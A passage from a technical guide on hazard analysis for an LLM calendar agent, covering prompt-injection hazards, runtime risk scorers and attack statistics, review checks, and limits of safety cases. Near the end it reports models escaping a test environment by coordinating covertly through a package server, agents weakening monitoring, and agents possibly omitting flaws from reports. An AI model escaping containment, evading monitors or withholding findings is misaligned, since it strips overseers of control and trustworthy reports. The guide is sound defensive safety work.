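| The harness labels all outside text | A weekly test invitation from an outside address, which should move the session to T1 | Treat every session as T1 until the test passes |
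| Users read what they approve | How often they refuse test requests that they should refuse | Below 80%, block the risky calls instead of asking |
| Colleagues do not plant instructions | A colleague's account that somebody has broken into | Hold every calendar change for approval |
| Users disconnect the server when they no longer need it | Days since each user's last booking | After 30 days, disconnect it and tell the user |
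| Somebody acts on these signs | The age of the oldest unanswered alert | After two working days, alert the administrator's manager |

Each row traces to an assumption, so the team can delete a check when its assumption no longer matters. Leveson acknowledges that warning signs may look like noise until after an accident. Those at Bhopal were easier to spot because almost everything there was wrong. She also warns that people tend to play down indicators that conflict with pressing goals. Agreeing on the response in advance helps because nobody then has to argue for it under a deadline.

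### When to analyse again

Accidents usually follow a change in the system or its surroundings, and Leveson observes that companies too often skip their own procedures for managing change. A short list of the changes that trigger a review of the ratings makes those procedures harder to skip.

| Trigger | What to reopen | Until the review is finished |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool server | The list of trust states; H-1 and H-3 for the new state | Do not connect it |
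| A changed tool description or input | Every record that relies on the approved copy | Block the server |
| A new model version | Records in which a control depends on the model's behaviour; tests of attacks | Keep the old version, or hold all outgoing email |
| New standing instructions | The same records as for a new model | Keep the old instructions |
| A wider permission, such as "always allow" for `send_email` | The unsafe control actions for that tool, in every trust state | Keep asking |
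| A new store of text, such as a memory | The rating for T0, which assumes that no outside text is present | Leave the store off |
| A loss or near miss, here or at another company | Every record that shares the failed assumption | Restrict the action involved |

Changing the system can itself be a control action with its own hazards. In analysing the trail application, Hong and colleagues examined what happens when data scientists replace the model or alter its prompt. One unsafe action was upgrading before anyone had analysed the effects, which could result from overconfidence in the new version's improvements. Upgrading late can also be unsafe if the old model performs badly, so any decision to keep the old version needs a deadline.

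Repeating the whole analysis after each change would take a lot of time. Rismani and colleagues needed 10 to 12 hours to apply one method to one stage, and at that rate eight changes a month would take 80 to 96 hours. If each record lists its trust state and controls, the team can reopen only the ratings that a change affects. A language model can also do some of the drafting.

Old logs can supply part of the evidence for a new rating. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) replay recorded sessions to see what a proposed gate would have done. If a stricter gate would have ended a session at the fourth step, a good log shows everything up to that point. The log must also record when any harm occurred, so that analysts can tell whether the gate would have prevented it.

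A gate that refuses a call and lets the agent try something else is harder to assess, because old logs don't record what the agent would do after a refusal. In a test with an agent that ran shell commands, Zhao and colleagues could not determine from a log of 7,200 sessions whether either of two such gates was acceptable. They then restored the saved state of the sessions that each gate would have interrupted and reran only those. They reached the same decisions as with live testing, using half as many agent calls.

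Replaying old sessions is valid only if nothing else has changed. If a supplier updates a model without changing its name, or an operator alters a tool without announcing it, the old sessions no longer represent the system. This can invalidate both the rating and the evidence for it.

### Scores computed while the agent runs

Some tools calculate a risk score for each action as it happens, but these scores may not replace a written rating. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) presents a program that checks every tool call before it runs. The program applies 170 rules, assigns one of five risk levels, and gives a verdict: allow the call, warn about it, block it or send it for review. On 300 test scenarios, it reached the right verdict in 95.0% of cases but the right risk level in only 73.7%. Many of the wrong levels confused "high" with "critical", which often lead to the same verdict. Because the levels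 are less reliable than the verdicts, a team should hesitate to copy them into its ratings.

Adding a language model as a second judge caught more dangerous calls but raised more false alarms:

| | Rules only | Rules and a model |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that should be blocked but get through, per 1,000 | 54 | 8 |
| Harmless calls flagged, per 1,000 | 23 | 90 |

Most of an agent's calls are harmless, so the second row largely determines how often the agent interrupts people. An agent that makes 1,000 harmless calls a week would trigger 67 more false alarms with the model than without it. Yang recommends using the rules and the model together where a missed action could do irreversible damage, and the rules alone for everyday programming.

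AgentTrust also tracks the session to recognise chains of steps that look harmless one at a time. Turning this feature off did not change the results, because the benchmarks present each action by itself. The tests therefore don't measure how well AgentTrust would handle an `update_event` call in T1, where only the earlier steps show that a stranger may have prompted the change.

*Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (Zhu and Yang, 2026) presents TrajGuard, which does track the sequence of steps. One language model scores each proposed action from 0 to 1, taking recent steps into account, and another scores the text that tools return. Both receive summaries of attacks that made progress in earlier tests. A score of 0.35 or more records a caution, and a score of 0.75 or more stops the run. Zhu and Yang chose these thresholds, so a score of 0.75 does not mean a 75% chance of harm.

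On test cases that had not contributed to those summaries, the strongest attack succeeded 41.8% of the time without TrajGuard and never with it. Completion of ordinary tasks fell only from 54.0% to 52.7%. However, the protected agent ran on a small model, Qwen3-4B, and the attacker could plant text only once, in one place. Zhu and Yang leave testing against attackers who know about the checks to future work. A company that adopts such a system should add "attackers do not know how the scorer works" to its list of assumptions.

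### Why an average can mislead

Teams often summarise scores as an average. Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, tested a research assistant built by NVIDIA. They planted text in its search results or misused it directly, and scored the effect from 0 to 1. The scores came from staged attacks, not live use, but the researchers intend them to track an agent's risk from one version to the next.

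In a few scenarios, the assistant readily put unrelated links or phrases from planted text into its reports. The researchers added instructions telling it not to, and the risk scores fell by about half on average, but at least one attack in each of these scenarios still scored the maximum of 1.

Each scenario in the main test used 21 attacks. Suppose that two of them always succeed and the other 19 never do. The average success rate is then 2 ÷ 21, or about 0.10. If a new instruction stops one of the two, the average halves to 0.05, but an attacker who uses the other still succeeds every time.

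The instruction might instead weaken every attack equally, for example by cutting the success rate from 40% to 20%. That is a real improvement, but if attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten falls only from 99% to 89%:

1 − 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.99

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

If one successful attack is enough to cause a serious loss, as when an agent forwards a diagnosis, the record should give the best attack's success rate and the number of attempts the company expects. An average is better for small harms that add up.

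The scores also contain measurement error. A language model assigned many of them, and its scores exactly matched those of human raters on 76.8% of a sample of 99 outputs. Almost all the disagreements were half a point, so the averages are probably more reliable than any individual score.

### What a runtime score leaves out

Scoring each tool call covers only the calls the agent makes, so it misses UCA-2, in which the agent never tells Bob that the meeting has moved, and UCA-4, in which the user leaves a changed server connected.

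A runtime score also arrives too late for many decisions. The company has to decide whether to permit the server before it has any calls to score, and whether to pay for a gate before it builds one. Somebody also has to decide where to place the checks and how high to set the thresholds, and those choices depend on how serious each hazard would be.

The scores are more useful as leading indicators. TrajGuard's cautions let the run continue, so they help only if somebody looks at them. The administrator could count them each week for every trust state and reopen the record for H-3 in T2 if the count doubled. A sudden fall to zero is also worth checking, because the scorer may have stopped working.

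## Checking the analysis

Someone other than the analyst, such as a manager, a customer or a regulator, has to accept a finished hazard analysis or send it back. The analysis often supports a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The reviewer rarely has time to repeat the work, and a long table of hazards can look thorough even if an important controller is missing from it.

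### Five checks

| Check | What a defect looks like on the page | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Trace each constraint up to a loss, and each loss down to a constraint | A constraint with no hazard number; an unsafe control action that no constraint mentions | The missing link, or a written reason for leaving it out |
| Look for control actions without feedback | An empty feedback cell; a cell that holds only the controller's own report | What the controller would see if the action had no effect |
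| Check that the analysis covers every trust state | Entries that name no state; one rating for the whole session | For each action in each state, an entry or a reason for having none |
| Test selected loss scenarios on the running system | The word "mitigated" with no date, version or log | The expected result, and a record of what happened |
| Compare the findings with known incidents | A list of incidents that refers to no entry in the analysis | The entry that would have predicted each incident |

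A program can check the wording first. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* runs eight automatic checks on a finished analysis. They flag words such as "adequate" and "timely" because nobody can test them. They also flag constraints that name no responsible controller, safety standards missing from a reference list, and any claim that the analysis is "complete". The calendar agent's second requirement should fail because it contains "promptly". But such a program checks only what the analyst wrote, so it can't detect a controller that the analyst left out.

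### The calendar agent under review

The calendar agent's analysis is a shortened example, and a reviewer would send parts of it back. Tracing upwards works well. The rule that holds `update_event` in an untrusted context leads to UCA-3, then H-3, then L-1 and L-3. Tracing downwards reveals gaps, because the table lists 11 unsafe control actions and the gate has rules only for UCA-1 to UCA-4. Some of the other seven have a control elsewhere. For example, the rule against connecting an unreviewed server covers UCA-10. But nothing checks that a notice contains the new time (UCA-5), although the gate could easily compare the email with the stored event.

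Some links between hazards and losses are open to argument. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o propose these links for five examples from the STPA handbook. It proposed every link in the handbook and some extra ones. In the radiation therapy example, the handbook does not link the unnecessary exposure of a non-patient to "physical injury to a patient or nonpatient during treatment". Raeisdanaei and colleagues consider this an oversight, but the handbook links the exposure to a different loss, so its authors may have meant the physical injury loss to cover other kinds of injury. Each loss should be worded precisely enough to show which hazards can lead to it.

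For the second check, the agent's only feedback after `send_email` is a bounce notice. If the mail system loses the message without sending one, the agent receives nothing, just as it would after a successful delivery. Bob's acceptance of an updated invitation would be better evidence that he knows the new time.

The third check reveals two more problems. The control structure lists four calls that the agent can request, but the table of unsafe control actions has rows for only two of them. One missing row, for room bookings, would read "In T2, the agent sends the server's operator private details of an event" [H-1]. UCA-3 also lists only T1, although the operator's text could prompt the same change in T2. The gate's rule already covers both states because it depends on the integrity label, so only the entry needs correcting.

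For the fourth check, the best scenarios to test are those with severe results and a control that nobody has yet seen work. Three would suit the calendar agent:

- Delay the calendar service until the harness times out, let the change go through, and see whether Bob gets a notice.
- Have the agent copy an outsider's text into an in-house meeting, then start a new session and see whether the text still has integrity 0.
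- Change one word in a test server's tool description and see whether the gate blocks the server.

The reviewer should write down the expected result before each test and read the outcome from the calendar and the mail log, because the agent's summary may be wrong. One run may be enough for the third test, since a program that compares two texts gives the same answer every time, but a scenario that depends on the model's choices needs many runs. The tests also need dummy accounts and an environment that someone has confirmed is isolated, as Anthropic's misconfigured exercises showed.

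A reviewer cannot inspect some controls, for example because a supplier owns them. Carlucci and colleagues had this problem with AI companies' internal controls. They gave each requirement one of three verdicts (evidenced, violated or unknown) and turned each "unknown" into a request for specific information. A reviewer can do the same, which is more honest than counting a control as present because a document mentions it.

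For the last check, UCA-1 would have predicted a calendar version of the GitHub leak, in which a planted invitation makes the agent email private details to a stranger. The calendar analysis has no counterpart to the Medicare breach, which OpenAI reported late, because none of its unsafe control actions covers telling the user late about a leak. Matches are easy to find once the outcome is known, so a match is stronger evidence if the analysts did not know about the incident, as with the STPA team at the fertiliser plant.

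### Why two analysts draw different diagrams

Two competent analysts can do all of this well and still produce different analyses. Carlucci and colleagues point out that analysts must use judgement to identify losses, draw the boundary, decide what counts as a controller and group scenarios. They present their own results as one defensible application of each method. In their view, the methods open these judgements to inspection but do not eliminate them.

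For the calendar agent, one analyst might draw a narrow boundary that leaves out L-2. Another might draw the model and the harness as separate boxes and ask early what the harness returns to the model after a timeout. An analyst who has worked on a help desk might add the support staff who can reset a user's permissions. These diagrams are all reasonable, but they lead to different findings.

This limits what an analyst can claim about completeness. Raeisdanaei and colleagues give the example of a small system with 20 control actions. Four types of unsafe control action for each make 80 table cells, and four types of loss scenario for each cell make 320 scenarios. If the analyst left a controller with three control actions out of the diagram, all 80 cells could be full, but another 12 cells and 48 scenarios would be missing and the table would not show it. The analyst can claim at most to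 have covered the diagram as it stood on a certain date.

Fixed modelling steps may make different analysts' results more consistent. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* sets out steps for deriving a control structure. The researchers first wrote these steps to justify their own reference diagram, and when they applied them to a real case, they often had to return to the source documents to confirm details. The paper also lists a minimum set of unsafe control actions and causes for every analyst to consider, though analysts who use the same list will tend to miss whatever it omits. The researchers did not have several analysts work separately and compare results, so the gain in consistency is still a conjecture.

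### Comparing independent analyses

A second analysis is most useful if the second analyst has the same documents but has not seen the first analysis. The comparison should start with the losses and the boundary, because one disagreement there can produce dozens of differences later in the analysis. It should then move to the control structures, and finally to the unsafe control actions. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on severity ratings, doesn't suit this task because the two analysts have no common list of items to rate.

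The entries have to be matched by meaning. An early version of the tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* compared identifiers and reported total disagreement between models that had merely named the same controllers differently. The present version divides the number of words two entries share by the number of different words in both, ignoring very common words, and accepts a match above 0.4. The method is simple, but it can go wrong in both directions:

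| First analyst | Second analyst | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent emails private event details to non-attendee | Agent sends colleague private appointment details | 3 ÷ 9 = 0.33 | No match, although both describe the same leak |
| Agent notifies Bob before changing event | Agent notifies Bob after changing event | 5 ÷ 7 = 0.71 | Match, although the order is opposite |

A second method, which compares sentence meanings numerically, matched 43 to 61 percentage points more of the losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and constraints than the first. The researchers treat its result as an upper limit. A person still has to read the pairs, and the unmatched entries deserve the most attention because each is either one analyst's mistake or the other's omission.

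The overlap also gives a rough estimate of what both analysts missed, by a method that ecologists use to count fish:

estimated total = (first analyst's entries × second analyst's entries) ÷ shared entries

Suppose one analyst finds 30 unsafe control actions, another finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40. Together the analysts found 36, so about four are missing. The formula assumes that the analysts work independently and that every entry is equally easy to find, but both assumptions are probably false. Analysts with the same training tend to find the same obvious entries and miss the same obscure ones, which makes the estimate too low. A large overlap is therefore only weak evidence that the analysis is complete, though a small one is still a clear sign that entries are missing.

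### Language models as analysts

A language model can supply a second analysis in minutes, but the early evidence on how well it does this is now mostly out of date. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tried ChatGPT on two systems that human experts had already analysed, an automatic emergency brake for cars and a system for managing electricity demand. ChatGPT was too unreliable to use without experts, but experts who worked with it through repeated exchanges seemed able to produce better results than experts alone. The study stopped at unsafe control actions and didn't cover the scenarios that explain them.

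Raeisdanaei and colleagues included the scenarios. They gave GPT-4o a picture of the control structure for the handbook's aircraft braking system, with lists of losses and hazards, and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA judged the results:

| | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe control actions | 39 | 6 | 5 |
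| Loss scenarios | 49 | 1 | 0 |

The second row is surprising because explaining an unsafe action is usually harder than listing one. The five scenarios in the paper may explain the score. One is that structural failure of a wing leads to loss of airframe integrity. The others involve a malfunctioning autopilot, an error in the taxiing system, a failed ground proximity system and a satellite communication error. Each consists only of a failure and the resulting hazard. None includes a braking command or the feedback behind it, so none explains why an unsafe control action would occur or why a safe one would have no effect. By contrast, the handbook's scenario of wheels sliding on a wet runway explains why the unit would not brake.

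The satellite appears in the analysis of aircraft braking because the list of hazards included the handbook's examples from other systems. Of the 50 scenarios, 22 cite a hazard from those other systems, and the judges marked all 22 correct and useful. Raeisdanaei and colleagues reply that a scenario may lead to a hazard without an unsafe control action. That is true when a command fails to take effect, but a satellite's radio plays no part in braking an aircraft. The score of 49 out of 50 shows that the judges found the scenarios plausible, but it is weak evidence that an engineer could use them.

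The printed unsafe control actions are better than the scenarios. Four of the five name a controller, a command and a context. The fifth is that the braking unit does not engage the autobrake "when required", which does not specify the context, and it is linked to the hazard of aircraft flying too close together. The prompts may explain part of the difference, because the one for unsafe control actions spelled out the five parts of an entry, whereas the one for scenarios required only a link to a hazard. An analyst could instead ask for each scenario to include the controller's belief, the feedback behind it and why that feedback was wrong.

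Current models are far ahead of GPT-4o and would probably write better scenarios, but better writing also makes a poor scenario harder to spot, so reviewers need to check the reasoning in each one. For their STPA, Carlucci and colleagues had a model propose loss scenarios and a separate instance group them. They warn that this help can skew which scenarios people consider. They also list ideas they rejected, including a data-theft route that proved unrealistic under the controls they had assumed. A reviewer should ask any team which entries came from a model and what the team rejected.

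### Applying STPA to the analysing tool

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to tools like the researchers' own. The hazards it identifies include unlogged model calls and results that a tool attributes to the wrong model version. From these hazards it derives eight rules for operating such a tool, including logging every call, recording the model version and treating the system description as untrusted. Another 21 rules govern what the tool writes.

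They then had the tool analyse its own description, while a program searched the results for phrases that corresponded to each rule:

| Models | Writing rules found, out of 21 | Operating rules found, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 18 | 8 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 12 | 3 |

The researchers conclude that a strong model can rediscover the operating rules from the tool's design. However, the prompt already contained all 29 rules, so the models may have repeated some of them. In a fairer test that left the rules out, the weaker pair found an average of 4.7 operating rules over three runs, compared with three when the prompt included them. Models can evidently find many of these hazards unaided.

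The researchers wrote 20 requests meant to provoke mistakes from the tool, such as inventing a safety standard or skipping a type of unsafe control action. The writing rules raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest raised it only to 1.05.

Other results show why a reviewer should ask for repeated runs with more than one model. An early experiment suggested that the operating rules fully appeared only with the complete set of instructions, but this pattern disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment under fixed settings. The choice of model also mattered. On three ordinary physical systems, GPT-4o produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. When the researchers retested four of the five models, the counts changed fairly little from run to run, but a model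 can be consistent and still miss the same hazards every time.

Practising safety engineers have not scored any of these analyses. The phrase-searching program and a language model acting as judge agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.39. The study therefore supports using such rules to improve the form of an analysis, but doesn't show whether 183 entries are better than 45, or whether an experienced engineer would have found something every model missed.

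### Unclear boundaries and unpredictable agents

A reviewer can check an analysis only if the method suits the system, and some researchers doubt that safety engineering suits advanced AI. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) argues that it isn't clear how to apply safety engineering to such systems, or whether it works. A safety argument starts from a system boundary. If analysts draw the boundary too narrowly, they overlook risks they are responsible for, and if they draw it too broadly, they take on risks they can't control. The argument also holds only in a specified operating environment, and usually only for intended use. Long contends that anyone who tries to make such an argument for a highly capable AI runs into unsolved problems from agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they reason.

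The escape of OpenAI models from their test environment in 2026 shows how hard it can be to decide where an agent's boundary lies. *Agent-Boundary Uncertainty* (Autio, 2026) reports that models in supposedly independent test runs shared discoveries through a package server that they had turned into a message board. Autio asks whether the agent was the model, one run of it, or the whole group connected by the server. An engineer would have something different to fix in each case. A control structure with a separate box for each run and no arrows between them would have been wrong, because it would have left out the communication through the server.

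The operating environment is just as hard to define. Anyone can send the calendar agent an invitation, and the operator of a tool server can rewrite its descriptions. Trust states help only with changes that somebody has foreseen. Restricting the argument to intended use would also exclude planted instructions, and with them most of H-3. That part of the objection is weaker against STPA, which treats hostile and accidental causes the same way.

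A safety argument also needs a usable account of how the system will behave. An engineer can read this from a thermostat's design, but even knowing what a language model has recognised is not enough to predict what it will do. In Anthropic's replays, stronger evidence that the target was real made Mythos 5 far more likely to acknowledge that it was real, but hardly changed how often it went ahead.

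Engineers can constrain an agent's actions without predicting its motives. The calendar agent's gate blocks an email containing the title of a colleague of Bob's medical appointment, whether the model is confused, has followed a planted instruction or is trying to cause embarrassment. Engineers can also divide an agent's capabilities among separate components. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* argues that if harm requires a combination of capabilities, separating them and controlling the connections turns some problems about a whole system into smaller ones that people can specify and check. For example, the component that reads strangers' invitations could have no access to `send_email`. The paper acknowledges that interactions between agents still pose risks.

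This reply is convincing for an agent with a few narrow tools, but less so when a single tool can do almost anything. A gate can check the recipient of an email, but a command that runs an arbitrary program may have effects that no rule can list in advance. Separating capabilities also fails if the components find a connection missing from the diagram, as happened in OpenAI's test runs.

An agent can also cause harm through permitted actions. If an agent asked to look for security flaws leaves one out of its report, every tool call may be allowed and every label correct. A gate can't force the agent to mention a flaw that nobody else knows about. Detecting the omission requires either an independent search or some knowledge of when the model is likely to withhold information, and the second option again requires predicting the model's behaviour.

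The agent must not be able to tamper with the controls. OpenAI's agents have weakened the company's monitoring. Carlucci and colleagues note that FRAM assumes people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions, and an agent that adapts to evade monitoring would violate that assumption.

A reviewer can accept some claims in an analysis and reject others. For a coding agent that can run any program, the reviewer can accept a claim that it can't reach the customer database if the network blocks the connection and a test confirms this. The reviewer should reject a claim that the agent will never hide a flaw in its code if the only evidence is the agent's good record.
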